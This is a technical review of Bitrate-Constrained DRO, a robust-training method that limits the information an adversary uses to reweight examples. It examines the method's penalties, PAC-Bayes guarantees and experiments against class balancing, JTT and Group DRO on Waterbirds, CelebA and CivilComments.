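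A classifier's bottleneck can discard a great deal of information without reducing accuracy. On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, Alemi and colleagues reached 80.12% accuracy with about 45 bits per image. With β = 0, the same network used over 10,000 bits and reached 78.87%. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the error rate rose sharply once the code carried fewer than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, because the code could no longer represent ten classes. An adversary that only decides whether to upweight an example needs at most 1 bit, so a bottleneck must allow less than 1 bit per example to restrict that decision.

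### Bits per example and bits per function

Suppose the adversary gives weight 1 to 100 of the 1,000 points and weight 0 to the rest. The code must then distinguish the two sets, which takes an average of

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.47 bits per example

If a Gaussian code has one coordinate and the means of the two sets are four standard deviations apart, the smallest possible penalty is slightly higher, at ½ log₂(1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 4²) = 0.64 bits. Like the divergence in a KL ball, both figures depend only on how many points the adversary selects.

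The bound is instead defined by the number of bits needed to describe the whole reweighting function. The table compares the two counts with the divergence in a KL ball.

| Points selected, of 1,000 | KL ball, bits | Bottleneck, bits per example | Arbitrary set, total bits | One of 1,000 features, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.3 | 0.29 | 282 | 10 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 0.47 | 464 | 10 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 995 | 10 |

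The bottleneck even makes small sets cheaper, whereas a KL ball makes them more expensive.

The bottleneck fits the formal definition only with an unhelpful prior, which draws a separate code for every training example independently from the standard Gaussian. With the output layer fixed, this is a prior over reweighting functions, and the adversary's KL divergence from it is the sum of the n penalties. This prior has no short descriptions for features, so selecting 100 points that share a background takes at least 469 bits, just as selecting any other 100 points does.

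The penalty is also too weak to keep the adversary away from mislabelled points in the example. At β = 0.1, the value the paper uses for Waterbirds, and η = 1.5, the four-standard-deviation code for the mislabelled points gives the adversary a payoff of about 0.07 and a penalty of about 0.045, so the adversary gains by using the code if the network can compute it.

Work on the information bottleneck has identified the same gap. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (2019) constructs an encoder that maps every training input to its recorded label. With two balanced classes, the code carries 1 bit per example, yet the encoder has memorised the training set and may do badly on new data. Similarly, BR-DRO's encoder could in principle memorise which images are mislabelled.

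Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, prove what a valid bound needs. If the encoder does not depend on the training data, the gap between test and training loss is at most roughly

√( (I(X; Z|Y) + 1) / n )

where I(X; Z|Y) is the information the code carries about the input beyond the label. If the encoder learns from the same data, their bound replaces I(X; Z|Y) with I(X; Z|Y) + I(φ; S), and the added term is the information that the encoder φ contains about the training set S. BR-DRO trains its encoder on the examples it weights, but its penalty covers only the code. The theorem is about classifiers, though the concern carries over. An adversary that has memorised mislabelled images would find high losses in the training set and do no better than chance on new images.

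### Limiting the information in the parameters

A penalty on the adversary's parameters would be closer to the definition. In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto (2017) make a network's parameters random and penalise the KL divergence of their trained distribution from a fixed prior. If each setting of the parameters is a reweighting function, this penalty has the same form as KL(δ‖π).

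This penalty, unlike the bottleneck, distinguishes a pattern from a list of exceptions. Achille and Soatto point out that the information needed to memorise labels grows linearly with the number of examples, while the information needed to learn the underlying distribution stays bounded. Similarly, naming a feature takes 10 bits whether the dataset has a thousand points or a million, but naming an arbitrary 10% of a million points takes about 469,000 bits. The bottleneck gives 0.47 bits per example in all of these cases.

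An experiment on CIFAR-10 with random labels tested the idea. An ordinary network fitted those labels, but as the penalty increased, the network abruptly stopped fitting them, near the point the theory predicted. With the real labels, the amount of information sufficient for a good fit levelled off as the dataset grew.

*Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) shows that the information in a network's parameters bounds the information it effectively uses in its activations, but not the other way round. Penalising an adversary's parameters would therefore also restrict its code, whereas penalising its code leaves the parameters free to store a list. The paper also warns that describing the millions of parameters in a typical network takes far more bits than describing all the training labels, though this is less of an obstacle for a small adversary.

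The bottleneck penalty does not distinguish simple groups from arbitrary ones, so the small network on the learner's features must also limit the adversary. Its size alone can't do this. Given up to 2,049 points in general position (with no unusual alignments), a linear function of 2,048 features can separate any subset from the rest. Waterbirds has only 1,113 training images of waterbirds, so even a linear adversary could in principle select any subset of them.

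The more likely explanation is that some subsets take much longer to learn. If the background strongly affects many features, training can quickly learn to use it, while picking out a scattered set of images requires a precise combination of small differences. The noise in z could add to this effect by masking small differences unless the encoder amplifies them. Michel and colleagues explained RP-DRO's robustness to noise in a similar way. If this is right, BR-DRO's protection against label noise depends on the learning rates and the length of training as well as on β.

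### The linear version

In the other version of BR-DRO, the adversary for each label is a linear layer with parameters v followed by a sigmoid, with no latent code. It gives an example x the weight sigmoid(v · f(x)), and the penalty is the squared norm ‖v‖².

This penalty follows from the KL divergence if δ and π are Gaussians with equal variance. Let the prior over parameters θ be centred on 0 and let δ be centred on v, both with variance s² in every direction. The normalising constants cancel, so

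log [δ(θ)/π(θ)] = (‖θ‖² − ‖θ − v‖²) / (2s²) = (2 v · θ − ‖v‖²) / (2s²)

The average of θ under δ is v, which gives

KL(δ‖π) = ‖v‖² / (2s²)

When s² = ½, the divergence equals ‖v‖², as in the earlier example of a linear adversary, so an information budget of γ caps the norm of v at √γ. If the two variances differed, the divergence would contain further terms that do not depend on v.

This argument relies on the average of the parameters, while the definition uses the average of the reweighting functions. The two would agree if the weight were linear in the parameters, but it is a sigmoid of the score. Suppose f(x) has a norm of 10 and v gives it a score of 3. The implemented weight is sigmoid(3) = 0.95. Under δ, the score has a variance of 50, and the average of the sigmoid is about 0.66. The implemented adversary therefore assigns more extreme weights than the averaged function whose KL divergence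 the penalty measures.

The squared norm depends on the adversary's parameters, so two settings that compute the same function can receive different penalties. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) criticises generalisation bounds that count information stored in unused parameters, although that information has no effect on generalisation. The squared norm avoids this problem because the best value for an unused parameter is zero, but it is affected by duplicate features. Suppose eight features are identical and the adversary needs a score of 3 when they all equal 1. Using one copy gives a squared norm of 9, while spreading the score evenly over all eight gives 8 × (3/8)² ≈ 1.1 for the same function. The penalty therefore favours spreading the score, which makes a property that many features encode easier to target than one that a single feature encodes.

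Which groups count as simple therefore depends on the learner. If training made every feature ten times larger, the adversary could compute the same weights with parameters one tenth the size, and a group that took 9 nats to select would take 0.09. The prior over functions of the image changes even though the prior over v is fixed, because f changes during training and depends on the data. The formal definition requires a prior that is fixed and independent of the data. A learner that had started to memorise wrong labels might develop features that make the mislabelled images easier to select. The bottleneck version has the same weakness because it uses the same features.

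### A penalty in place of a budget

Neither version measures γ, the hard limit on divergence. Instead, the user chooses β, which the paper treats as a Lagrange multiplier that sets the penalty per unit of divergence. For a fixed learner and an exact adversary, each value of γ that constrains the adversary has a corresponding β, but this correspondence changes as the learner improves.

In the Group DRO example with four groups, a penalty of 0.3 per nat led to a divergence of 0.68 nats from a uniform prior. If training halves all four losses, the same penalty leads to a divergence of only 0.20 nats, and the worst group's share of the weight drops from 80% to 54%. A fixed bound of 0.68 nats would have kept the share at 80%. With a fixed penalty, the adversary gets weaker as losses fall, which may make training more stable but may also reduce the rare group's weight before the learner has fitted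 that group.

The same penalty coefficient can also have different effects on different datasets. At β = 0.01, Alemi and colleagues' classifiers used about 10 bits per image on MNIST and about 45 on ImageNet. The settings reported in the BR-DRO paper also vary between datasets. Its datasets include FMoW, in which the model classifies land use from satellite images, and Camelyon17, in which it detects tumours in tissue slides.

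| Dataset | Top fraction for η | β, bottleneck | β, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| CelebA | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| CivilComments | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| FMoW | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

FMoW has one of the two lowest values for the bottleneck and the highest for the linear adversary, so neither column can be read as a ranking of how simple the groups are.

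A user could enforce a budget by measuring the divergence during training, raising β when it is too high and lowering β when it is too low. For the bottleneck, this would control the average bits per example. For the linear adversary, it would control ‖v‖², which is closer to γ, but the number of nats still depends on the prior variance s². For example, ‖v‖² = 9 corresponds to 9 nats if s² = ½ and 2.25 nats if s² = 2.

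### Several stationary points

When the learner is fixed and the adversary chooses from a finite set of reweighting functions, exponential weights give the adversary's exact best response. This formula no longer applies with neural networks. The adversary's payoff is linear in the weights but not concave in the parameters that produce them, and the learner's loss is not convex in its own parameters. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* notes that the game may therefore have several local equilibria or stationary points, and that the adversary's problem has no exact dual of the kind DRO methods usually solve. Alternating gradient steps may settle at a point where neither player can improve by a small change, even though a much more harmful reweighting exists within the limit.

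The bottleneck is in such a trap when its code is pure noise and the output layer ignores it. Changing the encoder alone then has no effect on the weights, and changing how the output layer uses the code gives no gain on average, because the code is unrelated to the losses. Both have to change together before the adversary can target a group. Until then, every example with the same label has the same weight, and the adversary can only shift weight between labels or raise and lower all the weights at once. Alemi and colleagues observed that their encoder collapsed in a similar way when β was too large, losing essentially all the information about the class.

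The sigmoid can also slow the adversary down. Its slope is 0.25 at a score of 0 but only about 0.0025 at a score of −6. If the adversary gives a group almost no weight early in training and the group's loss rises later, the first gradient steps toward that group are about a hundred times smaller than they would be from a score of 0. The norm penalty helps by pulling the parameters back toward zero.

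Returning the average parameters makes sense when the loss is convex in the parameters, because the averaged model's loss on any fixed reweighting is then no higher than the average loss over the rounds. This guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, whose loss isn't convex in the parameters, and averaging the parameters of two networks with low loss can produce a network with high loss.

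## What the theorems guarantee

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* proves its theorems for a formal adversary with a fixed prior and a hard budget, not for the networks that BR-DRO trains. The theorems bound both the error in estimating the worst-case risk from a finite training set and the pessimism of the resulting learner. The estimation bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which uses the KL divergence from a prior to measure how misleading a choice made after seeing the data can be.

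### PAC-Bayes

Suppose someone picks a reweighting function before seeing any data. Its reweighted loss on the training set is then an average of n independent terms. If these terms span a range of width B, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − ω, the true reweighted loss exceeds the average by at most

B √( log(1/ω) / (2n) )

The learner needs a guarantee for whichever function is worst, and among many functions, some will have a training loss well below their true loss by chance. Requiring the inequality to hold for all K functions at once adds log K to log(1/ω), which is 6.9 nats for K = 1,000.

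PAC-Bayes (the first part stands for "probably approximately correct") replaces log K with a KL divergence from a prior, so it also covers infinite sets and uneven priors. The bound holds for any prior fixed before the data, and a badly chosen prior only makes it loose. Most PAC-Bayes results put the prior on models. In the standard form that Atbir and colleagues quote, ν is a prior over models, ρ is the distribution over models that training produces, and losses lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − ω, the average true loss under ρ exceeds the average training loss by at most

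√( [KL(ρ‖ν) + log(2√n/ω)] / (2n) )

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* instead holds the learner fixed and puts the prior on reweighting functions. Let D(w) be the true reweighted loss under w minus its training value. The Donsker–Varadhan formula gives, for any positive λ and any δ,

λ E_δ[D] ≤ KL(δ‖π) + log E_π[exp(λ D(w))]

The last term involves only the prior, which does not depend on the data. Hoeffding's argument therefore applies to each w separately, and the average of exp(λD(w)) over possible training sets is at most exp(λ²B²/(8n)). By Markov's inequality, E_π[exp(λD(w))] exceeds this value by a factor of more than 1/ω with probability at most ω. Dividing by λ and choosing the best λ gives, for every δ within the budget at once,

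E_δ[D] ≤ B √( (γ + log(1/ω)) / (2n) )

So γ limits both how sharply the adversary can single out a group and how much it can exploit coincidences in the training set. The two are closely related, because a budget that lets the adversary favour random sets with many mislabelled points, as in the 1,000-point example, also lets it favour functions whose training loss is wrong by chance.

### Theorem 5.1

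The theorem is about the threshold form of CVaR, with the adversary's weights restricted to 𝒲(γ) and to values between 0 and 1:

R(θ, η, w) = η + (1/α) E[(ℓ − η) w]

If the loss lies between 0 and M, the terms in this average span a range of M/α. Write V(γ) for the lowest worst-case value of R that any learner and threshold could achieve on the true distribution. Theorem 5.1 states that the learner and threshold fitted to the training set have, with probability at least 1 − ω, a worst-case value of at most V(γ) plus a constant times

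(M/α) √( [γ + log(1/ω) + (d + 1) log(κ²n/γ) + log n] / (2n − 1) )

Here d is the number of learner parameters, and κ is the largest change in the loss per unit change in those parameters.

The third term appears because training also chooses the learner after seeing the data. The proof covers the space of parameters and thresholds with a fine grid, so every learner is near a grid point with almost the same loss. The number of grid points grows like (κ/ε)^(d+1), where ε is the permitted difference in loss, and requiring the PAC-Bayes bound to hold at all of them adds the logarithm of that number. The proof concludes by applying the result to both the trained learner and the best possible learner.

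The next table compares two budgets for Waterbirds (n = 4,795). The smaller is 7 nats, enough to pick one of 1,000 features, and the larger is 322 nats, the amount needed to name the 100 mislabelled points in the earlier example. The error is given in units of M/α, assuming κ = 1, ω = 0.05 and a hidden constant of 1.

| Terms included | γ = 7 nats | γ = 322 nats |
|---|---|---|
| γ only | 0.027 | 0.18 |
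| γ, log(1/ω) and log n | 0.044 | 0.19 |
| All, with 4,098 parameters | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| All, with 25 million parameters | 130 | 84 |

For a fixed learner, the budget affects the error. At α = 0.1, the errors in the second row are 0.44M and 1.9M. The 1.9M figure is useless because setting η = M already keeps the worst-case value at or below M for every learner.

The bottom row is for a network about the size of the ResNet-50 that BR-DRO uses for images. Its learner term is 163 million nats at γ = 7. The resulting error of 130 M/α guarantees nothing, because R cannot exceed M/α. Reducing the error to 0.1M at α = 0.1 would take about three trillion images. Retraining only the final layer, which has 4,098 parameters for two classes, would not make the bound informative either, even if the features were fixed before the data were drawn.

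In the last two rows, the error also falls as the budget grows, which happens in the stated bound whenever γ is below d + 1. This is an artefact of the proof, which sets the grid spacing in proportion to √(γ/n) and so uses a coarser grid for a larger budget. Using the same grid for all budgets removes the artefact, but for the large network, raising the budget from 7 to 322 nats then changes the error by less than one part in a million.

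### Small groups and the Group DRO bound

A bound on R must be converted into a bound on a group's loss. If w selects a group that makes up a fraction p of the data, then R = η + (p/α)(group loss − η), so an error of 0.044 M/α in R becomes an error of 0.044 M/p in the group's loss. For waterbirds on land, p is 1.2% and the error is 3.8M, even for a fixed learner and a budget of 7 nats. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the group's 56 images gives an error of 0.30M, including the 6.9 nats for picking one of 1,000 features. The theorem is so much weaker here because it uses only the range of the terms and doesn't account for most of them being zero.

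For comparison, the paper's appendix derives a bound for Group DRO with K known groups, in which the error is of order

M √( [log(2K/ω) + (d + 1) log(1 + κ²n)] / (2n) )

The proof of this bound wrongly divides by the size of the whole training set, although each group's average loss uses only that group's examples. The bound has no factor of 1/α, which makes Group DRO look much easier to estimate. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) proves a worst-group bound, with the KL divergence taken over models, that correctly divides by each group's own size. For a fixed learner and the four Waterbirds groups, the first term under the root gives an error of 0.023M when divided by 2 × 4,795 (the whole training set) and 0.21M when divided by 2 × 56 (the smallest group).

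The difference should therefore be corrected for group size before it is attributed to group labels. Labels do make the group easier to find. Choosing among four known groups adds log 4 = 1.4 nats, whereas the budget in the example adds 7 nats.

### Estimation error without an information budget

Theorem 5.1 does not establish that limiting the adversary gives tighter estimates of the worst-case risk, which the paper presents as one benefit. The theorem's upper bound on the error grows with γ, but the error itself may not.

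Ordinary CVaR is fairly easy to estimate even without an information budget, because against a fixed learner the adversary effectively chooses only the threshold η. Levy and colleagues therefore treat CVaR training as ordinary training with η as one extra parameter. They prove that the true CVaR exceeds its average estimate from n examples by at most an amount of order M/√(αn), which is about 0.05M for n = 4,795 and α = 0.1. Atbir and colleagues show that the estimate stays within (M/α)√(log(2/ω)/(2n)) of its average with probability at least 1 − ω, which adds 0.20M. If the constant in the first bound is about 1, the total is about 0.24M, smaller than the 0.32M from the PAC-Bayes derivation with a budget of 7 nats.

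Bounds for trained models need no adversary term either. Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, prove that the main error is of order

√( CVaR × KL(ρ‖ν) / (αn) )

apart from logarithmic terms, where CVaR is the value on the training set and the divergence is over models. The error shrinks as the training CVaR falls, and α appears inside the root, whereas Theorem 5.1 has 1/α outside it.

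The risk under a limited adversary may even be harder to estimate, because selecting the worst of 1,000 features requires comparing 1,000 noisy averages, while an unlimited adversary needs only a threshold. A better argument for the budget is that it changes which risk the learner minimises. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* also makes this argument, and restricts the adversary even when there is enough data to estimate the risk well. It warns that V(γ) could still be high if the permitted functions can separate the mislabelled points.

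### Pessimism as excess risk

The paper defines pessimism formally as the excess risk

max over w in 𝒲(γ) of | min over θ, η of R(θ, η, w) − R(θ̂, η̂, w) |

where θ̂ and η̂ are the trained learner and threshold. For each permitted reweighting, it compares the trained learner with the one that would have been best for that reweighting, and it reports the largest gap. The threshold has to stay between 0 and M. For a fixed w, R is linear in η, so without this limit the minimum would usually be minus infinity.

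Even an exact solution of the game can be pessimistic. Suppose half the examples have the label 0 and half have the label 1, and the learner must predict one number c for every example, with squared error as the loss. The adversary can choose either group or a mixture of the two. At α = ½ the threshold then drops out. The learner's best choice is c = ½, which gives a loss of ¼ on each group. A learner that knew which group would appear at test time could reach zero loss, so the pessimism is ¼.

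The gap is defined only over permitted reweightings. It is an upper bound on the loss from preparing for the wrong shift if the true shift lies in 𝒲(γ), as the simple-group assumption requires. Gaps under different budgets are also hard to compare, because a larger budget enlarges the set over which the gap is measured.

### Theorem 5.2 and kernel spaces

Theorem 5.2 bounds pessimism under the assumption that some prior makes 𝒲(γ) a kernel space, meaning a set of smooth functions built from a sequence of components. The paper gives no bound for a general prior. Each component has an eigenvalue, which determines how much of that component a function of a given norm can contain. The theorem requires the j-th eigenvalue to fall at least as fast as j^(−2/γ), with γ below 2. At the slowest allowed rate, the tenth eigenvalue is about 1/100 of the first when γ = 1 and about 1/10,000 when γ = ½.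 In this theorem γ is a smoothness exponent rather than a number of nats, and the paper does not construct a prior that connects the two.

With a bound B on the norm of the reweighting functions, the stated estimation error is of order

(1/n) [ log(1/ω) + (d + 1) log(n B^(−γ) κ^(γ/2)) ]

and the excess risk is of order B. The 1/n rate would be much faster than the 1/√n of Theorem 5.1. It is doubtful, however. The proof has the adversary fit a smooth function to the losses and bounds the squared error of that fit. Its main inequality implies an error of order n^(−2/(2+γ)) for the adversary's part, which is slower than 1/n for every positive γ. At γ = 1 and n = 4,795, this is 17 times larger. The exponent then appears as (γ + 2)/γ in one line and 2/(γ + 2) in another. Going from a squared error to a difference in risk would normally also require a square root. For a network with 25 million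 parameters the correction hardly matters, because the learner's term alone is about 44,000.

The excess-risk bound follows from the size of the weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weighted difference between two losses is at most M times the root mean square of w, which is at most a constant times B. Smaller weights therefore reduce the measured pessimism, but they do not necessarily make the learner less pessimistic in any useful sense. If B is so small that every permitted w averages less than α, the best threshold is η = 0. Halving B then halves the measured pessimism, but training still selects the same learner because the objective halves for every learner.

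### Theorem 5.4 and the uniform equilibrium

Theorem 5.4 assumes that some prior makes 𝒲(γ) a class with VC dimension of order γ. VC dimension is usually defined for classes of functions that take only the values 0 and 1. But 𝒲(γ) contains the average of any two of its members, and the average of two different such functions equals ½ somewhere. So no prior can satisfy the assumption literally unless 𝒲(γ) has only one member. The theorem makes more sense as a result about an adversary that mixes over groups from a VC class.

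A class of VC dimension γ can select at most about n^γ different subsets of n points. The adversary keeps a probability for each of these K subsets and updates the probabilities with exponential weights. The learner uses a no-regret strategy, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. For convex losses, the averages of both players' choices over T rounds approach the equilibrium at a rate of

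√(log K / T), or about √(γ log n / T)

With γ = 7 and n = 4,795, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 5,900 rounds, ignoring constants. That is manageable, but each round could require updating up to 6 × 10²⁵ probabilities. BR-DRO avoids this by training a network instead, but the theorem does not apply to the network.

The theorem also bounds the excess risk on the training set by a constant times (M/α)(1 − n^(−γ)). The proof assumes that the adversary's equilibrium distribution is uniform over the K subsets, which the paper asserts without proof and which is false in general. The bound follows from this assumption because the total variation distance from a uniform distribution to any other is at most 1 − 1/K.

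The example with one predicted number shows why. If the labels of the first group stay at 0 but those of the second have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.2, the group losses are c² and (1 − c)² + 0.2. The learner minimises the larger loss at c = 0.6, where both are 0.36. For c = 0.6 to be the learner's best response, the adversary must put 60% of its probability on the second group and 40% on the first. If the variance is 1 instead, the adversary must put all its probability on the second group. Two equally large groups form a class of VC dimension 1, so this counterexample falls within the theorem's setting.

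Without uniformity, the distance between the two distributions can be as large as 1, and the bound becomes a constant times M/α. This barely weakens the bound, because the factor 1 − n^(−γ) is already 0.9998 for Waterbirds at γ = 1 and differs from 1 by about 10⁻²⁶ at γ = 7. If losses lie between 0 and M and weights are at most 1/α, the excess risk is already at most on the order of M/α. The theorem therefore gives no evidence that a budget of practical size makes the learner less pessimistic.

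### Bounds with a weight cap and a divergence limit

More informative guarantees are possible if the groups are known and the prior over models comes from data. Atbir and colleagues study an adversary that chooses shares q(g) of K known subgroups, given a reference distribution π(g). Its objective is

max over q of Σ q(g) L(θ, g), with D_f(q‖π) ≤ β and q(g) ≤ π(g)/α for every g

where D_f is any f-divergence, such as KL. A very large β leaves only the cap, which gives CVaR over subgroups. As α goes to 0, only the divergence limit remains. The reference distribution has the same role here as the prior over known groups in KL-penalised Group DRO. The PAC-Bayes prior ν is separate from it, because it is a distribution over models.

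Their main result for subgroups applies to a single model h drawn from the trained distribution ρ. With losses between 0 and 1 and n_g examples in subgroup g, the true worst-case risk exceeds its training value by at most

√( Σ π(g) [ log⁺(ρ(h)/ν(h)) + log(2K√n_g/ω) ] / (2α n_g) )

with probability at least 1 − ω, where log⁺ replaces negative values with zero. The proof applies PAC-Bayes to each subgroup, combines the results, and uses the cap to bound the reweighted error by 1/α times the average error under π. The divergence limit β does not appear in the result. Tightening it can lower the worst-case risk, but it does not lower this estimation error, whereas in Theorem 5.1 the divergence limit is itself part of the error.

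If π equals the subgroups' shares of the data, the average of 1/n_g under π is K/n, so tiny subgroups do not dominate. For the four Waterbirds groups at α = 0.1, with ω = 0.05 and a model to which ρ and ν give equal density, the error is 0.18 with this π and 0.47 with a uniform π. Using the data shares tightens the bound but also weakens the adversary, because the cap then limits waterbirds on land to 11.7% of the weight.

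In their experiments, Atbir and colleagues used classes as subgroups and trained small networks by minimising the bounds directly. They tested 19 datasets and focused on the four most imbalanced, including one for detecting oil spills (4% positive) and one of mammography data (2% positive). On these four, the subgroup bound gave the best F-scores, ahead of two bounds that treat every example as its own subgroup. On the other 15, the subgroup bound was best on 9 and their own single-example bound on 6.

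The bounds were often informative because half of the training data was used to learn the prior. Training on the other half used a learning rate of 10⁻⁸ for ten passes, which barely changed the network's weights. For the mammography data, the resulting divergence is well below one nat by a rough calculation. The guarantee is therefore close to an ordinary evaluation on held-out data, and the size of the network hardly affects it.

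One could also combine the two kinds of prior by applying the change of measure to the model and the reweighting function together. This replaces the learner's term in Theorem 5.1 with KL(ρ‖ν), so the total under the root is about KL(ρ‖ν) + γ, plus logarithmic terms. With a prior learned from separate data, that total could be a few dozen nats instead of 163 million.

Even an informative bound cannot be used to choose the adversary's strength. Atbir and colleagues tried six values of α from 0.01 to 0.9. The bound was always tightest at 0.9, where the adversary is weakest, but another value gave the best F-score in 68 of 76 comparisons. The same problem applies to the information budget γ. With a fixed grid, both V(γ) and the estimation error in Theorem 5.1 can only rise with γ, so minimising the bound would always give a budget of zero.

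## Experiments in which the limit improves worst-group accuracy

The case for BR-DRO therefore rests mostly on experiments. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* reports worst-group accuracy roughly 9 to 16 points higher for BR-DRO than for CVaR on three standard datasets. However, class balancing, which has no adversary, comes within about a point of BR-DRO on all three, so the scores alone are weak evidence that the adversary works as intended.

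### The 2023 benchmark

The paper used a ResNet-50 for the Waterbirds and CelebA images and the language model BERT for CivilComments, with five runs per method. It tuned BR-DRO by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels, and took the other methods' settings from earlier papers. Only Group DRO used group labels in training. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with standard errors between 0.3 and 1.0.

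| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.0 | 46.9 | 57.2 |
| CVaR | 75.5 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| Class balancing | 85.8 | 80.4 | 67.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.6 | 81.3 | 69.4 |
| BR-DRO, bottleneck | 86.3 | 80.9 | 68.7 |
| BR-DRO, linear | 86.4 | 80.4 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 91.1 | 88.4 | 70.0 |

The abstract's claim that BR-DRO matches Group DRO is true only on CivilComments, where the gap of 1.1 to 1.3 points is not much larger than its standard error. BR-DRO is almost 5 points behind on Waterbirds and about 8 behind on CelebA, and both gaps are roughly ten times their standard error. The results section's more modest claim, that BR-DRO recovers a large part of the gap between CVaR and Group DRO, is accurate. BR-DRO recovers about two thirds of that gap on the image datasets and almost nine tenths on CivilComments.

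BR-DRO improves worst-group accuracy but lowers average accuracy. On CelebA, its average accuracy was 86.7% to 87.7%, compared with 95.4% for ERM and 92.3% for Group DRO. The drop was smaller on Waterbirds, where average accuracy was about 94% for BR-DRO and 97.1% for ERM.

### Just Train Twice and class balancing

Just Train Twice (JTT) upweights errors without restricting which examples can gain weight. It first trains a network briefly by ERM, which should rely on the misleading feature and misclassify the exceptions. It then trains a second network on a dataset that repeats each misclassified example many times. JTT scored higher than both versions of BR-DRO on all three datasets, but by less than a point. So when no label noise is added, a method can reach these scores without limiting the adversary's choice of examples.

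Class balancing is simpler still, because it samples the classes equally often and otherwise trains by ERM, with no extra settings to tune. BR-DRO's worst-group accuracy was higher by 0.5 to 0.6 points on Waterbirds, 0 to 0.5 on CelebA and 1.0 to 1.2 on CivilComments, but none of these differences is much more than one standard error. The adversary's clearest benefit was on CelebA, where average accuracy was 1.8 to 2.8 points higher than with class balancing. On CivilComments, average accuracy was about a point lower.

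Balancing the classes helps on CelebA because only 15% of the training images show blond people. Giving those images half of the total weight raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%. On Waterbirds, balancing raises the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 2.5% but lowers the share of landbirds on water, so the two rare groups still make up 5% combined.

Tuning may account for much of the improvement over ERM. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method and ran each five times. Their ERM networks reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, as noted in the first section, and 79.7% on CelebA, which is 33 points above the ERM baseline in the table. BR-DRO's best scores on these two datasets are only about a point higher. On CivilComments, tuned ERM reached 61.3%, more than 7 points below BR-DRO, but class balancing reached 67.5% in the same experiments.

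The appendix of *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* adds comparisons with GEORGE and BPA, which cluster the training examples by a trained network's features and then reweight whole clusters, much as Group DRO reweights groups. BPA also takes the size of each cluster into account. GEORGE scored 77.3% on Waterbirds and 64.9% on CelebA, while BPA scored 85.2% and 81.7%, about the same as BR-DRO. Restricting the adversary to sets of examples with similar features seems to help, and clustering can do this without an information penalty.

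The BR-DRO experiments lack a control in which the adversary can use only the label. This would show how much of BR-DRO's score comes from shifting weight between classes. Lahoti and colleagues ran a similar comparison for ARL, and it suggested that much of ARL's gain on the Adult dataset came from correcting class imbalance.

### Which examples gain weight

The training examples with the most weight provide more direct evidence. At every epoch, the researchers took the top tenth by weight and measured its precision (the share that belongs to a minority group) and its recall (the share of the minority that it contains). On Waterbirds, the top tenth is about 480 images and the minority is 240, so precision cannot exceed 50%. Choosing images at random would give a precision of 5%.

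BR-DRO's precision was consistently much higher than CVaR's on Waterbirds and CelebA. Late in training, it was also higher than JTT's at similar recall, which suggests that JTT upweighted a larger set of examples.

Upweighting one class could produce part of this result on CelebA. Blond men are 0.9% of all training images but 5.7% of the images of blond people, so an adversary that upweighted every blond person would raise precision almost sevenfold without distinguishing men from women. Upweighting one class could not produce the result on Waterbirds, because the minority makes up 5.0% of each class.

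The researchers also varied the strength of the penalty. As they weakened it in the bottleneck version, precision and recall fell toward those of CVaR. In both versions, worst-group accuracy was close to CVaR's under a weak penalty and improved only when the penalty was fairly strong. This is the best evidence in the paper that the penalty matters, because the adversary's inputs and architecture stayed the same. It is especially informative about the bottleneck, whose penalty does not in itself favour simple groups but in practice seems to steer the adversary toward the minority.

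BR-DRO's adversary finds the minority much better than CVaR does, so it is a little puzzling that BR-DRO does not clearly beat class balancing. The paper's partial explanation is that BR-DRO gets better at identifying the minority as training continues, but reweighting has little effect late in training, when the network already fits most examples. The paper also suggests that a different loss function might make better use of the late weights, but does not test this.

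### Label noise

Another experiment randomly flipped a growing share of the training labels in Waterbirds and CelebA. Without added noise, JTT did as well as BR-DRO or slightly better, but with noise, BR-DRO had clearly higher worst-group accuracy than JTT, CVaR and ERM. The comparison did not include class balancing, which would have been a natural control because it does not depend on the losses.

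The paper explains this by arguing that no simple function picks out randomly mislabelled examples. But BR-DRO's adversary, like ARL's, also receives the recorded label, and a wrong label changes the group to which an image appears to belong. If 10% of the Waterbirds labels flip, about 350 landbirds on land acquire the label "waterbird", while only about 50 real waterbirds on land keep theirs. If an adversary then upweighted every image labelled "waterbird" on a land background, about seven in eight of those images would be mislabelled. The two apparent minority groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, would together contain 95% of all the wrong labels.

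The earlier counting argument does not cover this case, because label errors change which images belong to a set such as "labelled waterbird, on land". A function that also depended on the type of bird shown could do even more damage by selecting images that look like landbirds but are labelled "waterbird".

BR-DRO's robustness to noise therefore needs further explanation. The penalty may keep the weights fairly close together. Among the landbirds on land, correct labels would outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so the wrong ones would not dominate unless each had about nine times the weight of a correct one. JTT can easily exceed that ratio, since Idrissi and colleagues considered repeating its misclassified examples up to 100 times. If the penalty does keep the weights close, some of BR-DRO's robustness comes from this limit on reweighting, and some from the simplicity of the groups.

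A synthetic task illustrates the intended behaviour. Each input has a core feature centred on the true label (+1 or −1), a spurious feature centred on an attribute that usually equals the label, and features that are pure noise. Some of the labels are then flipped. For this task BR-DRO used a linear adversary with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of its parameters, which favours functions that use few features.

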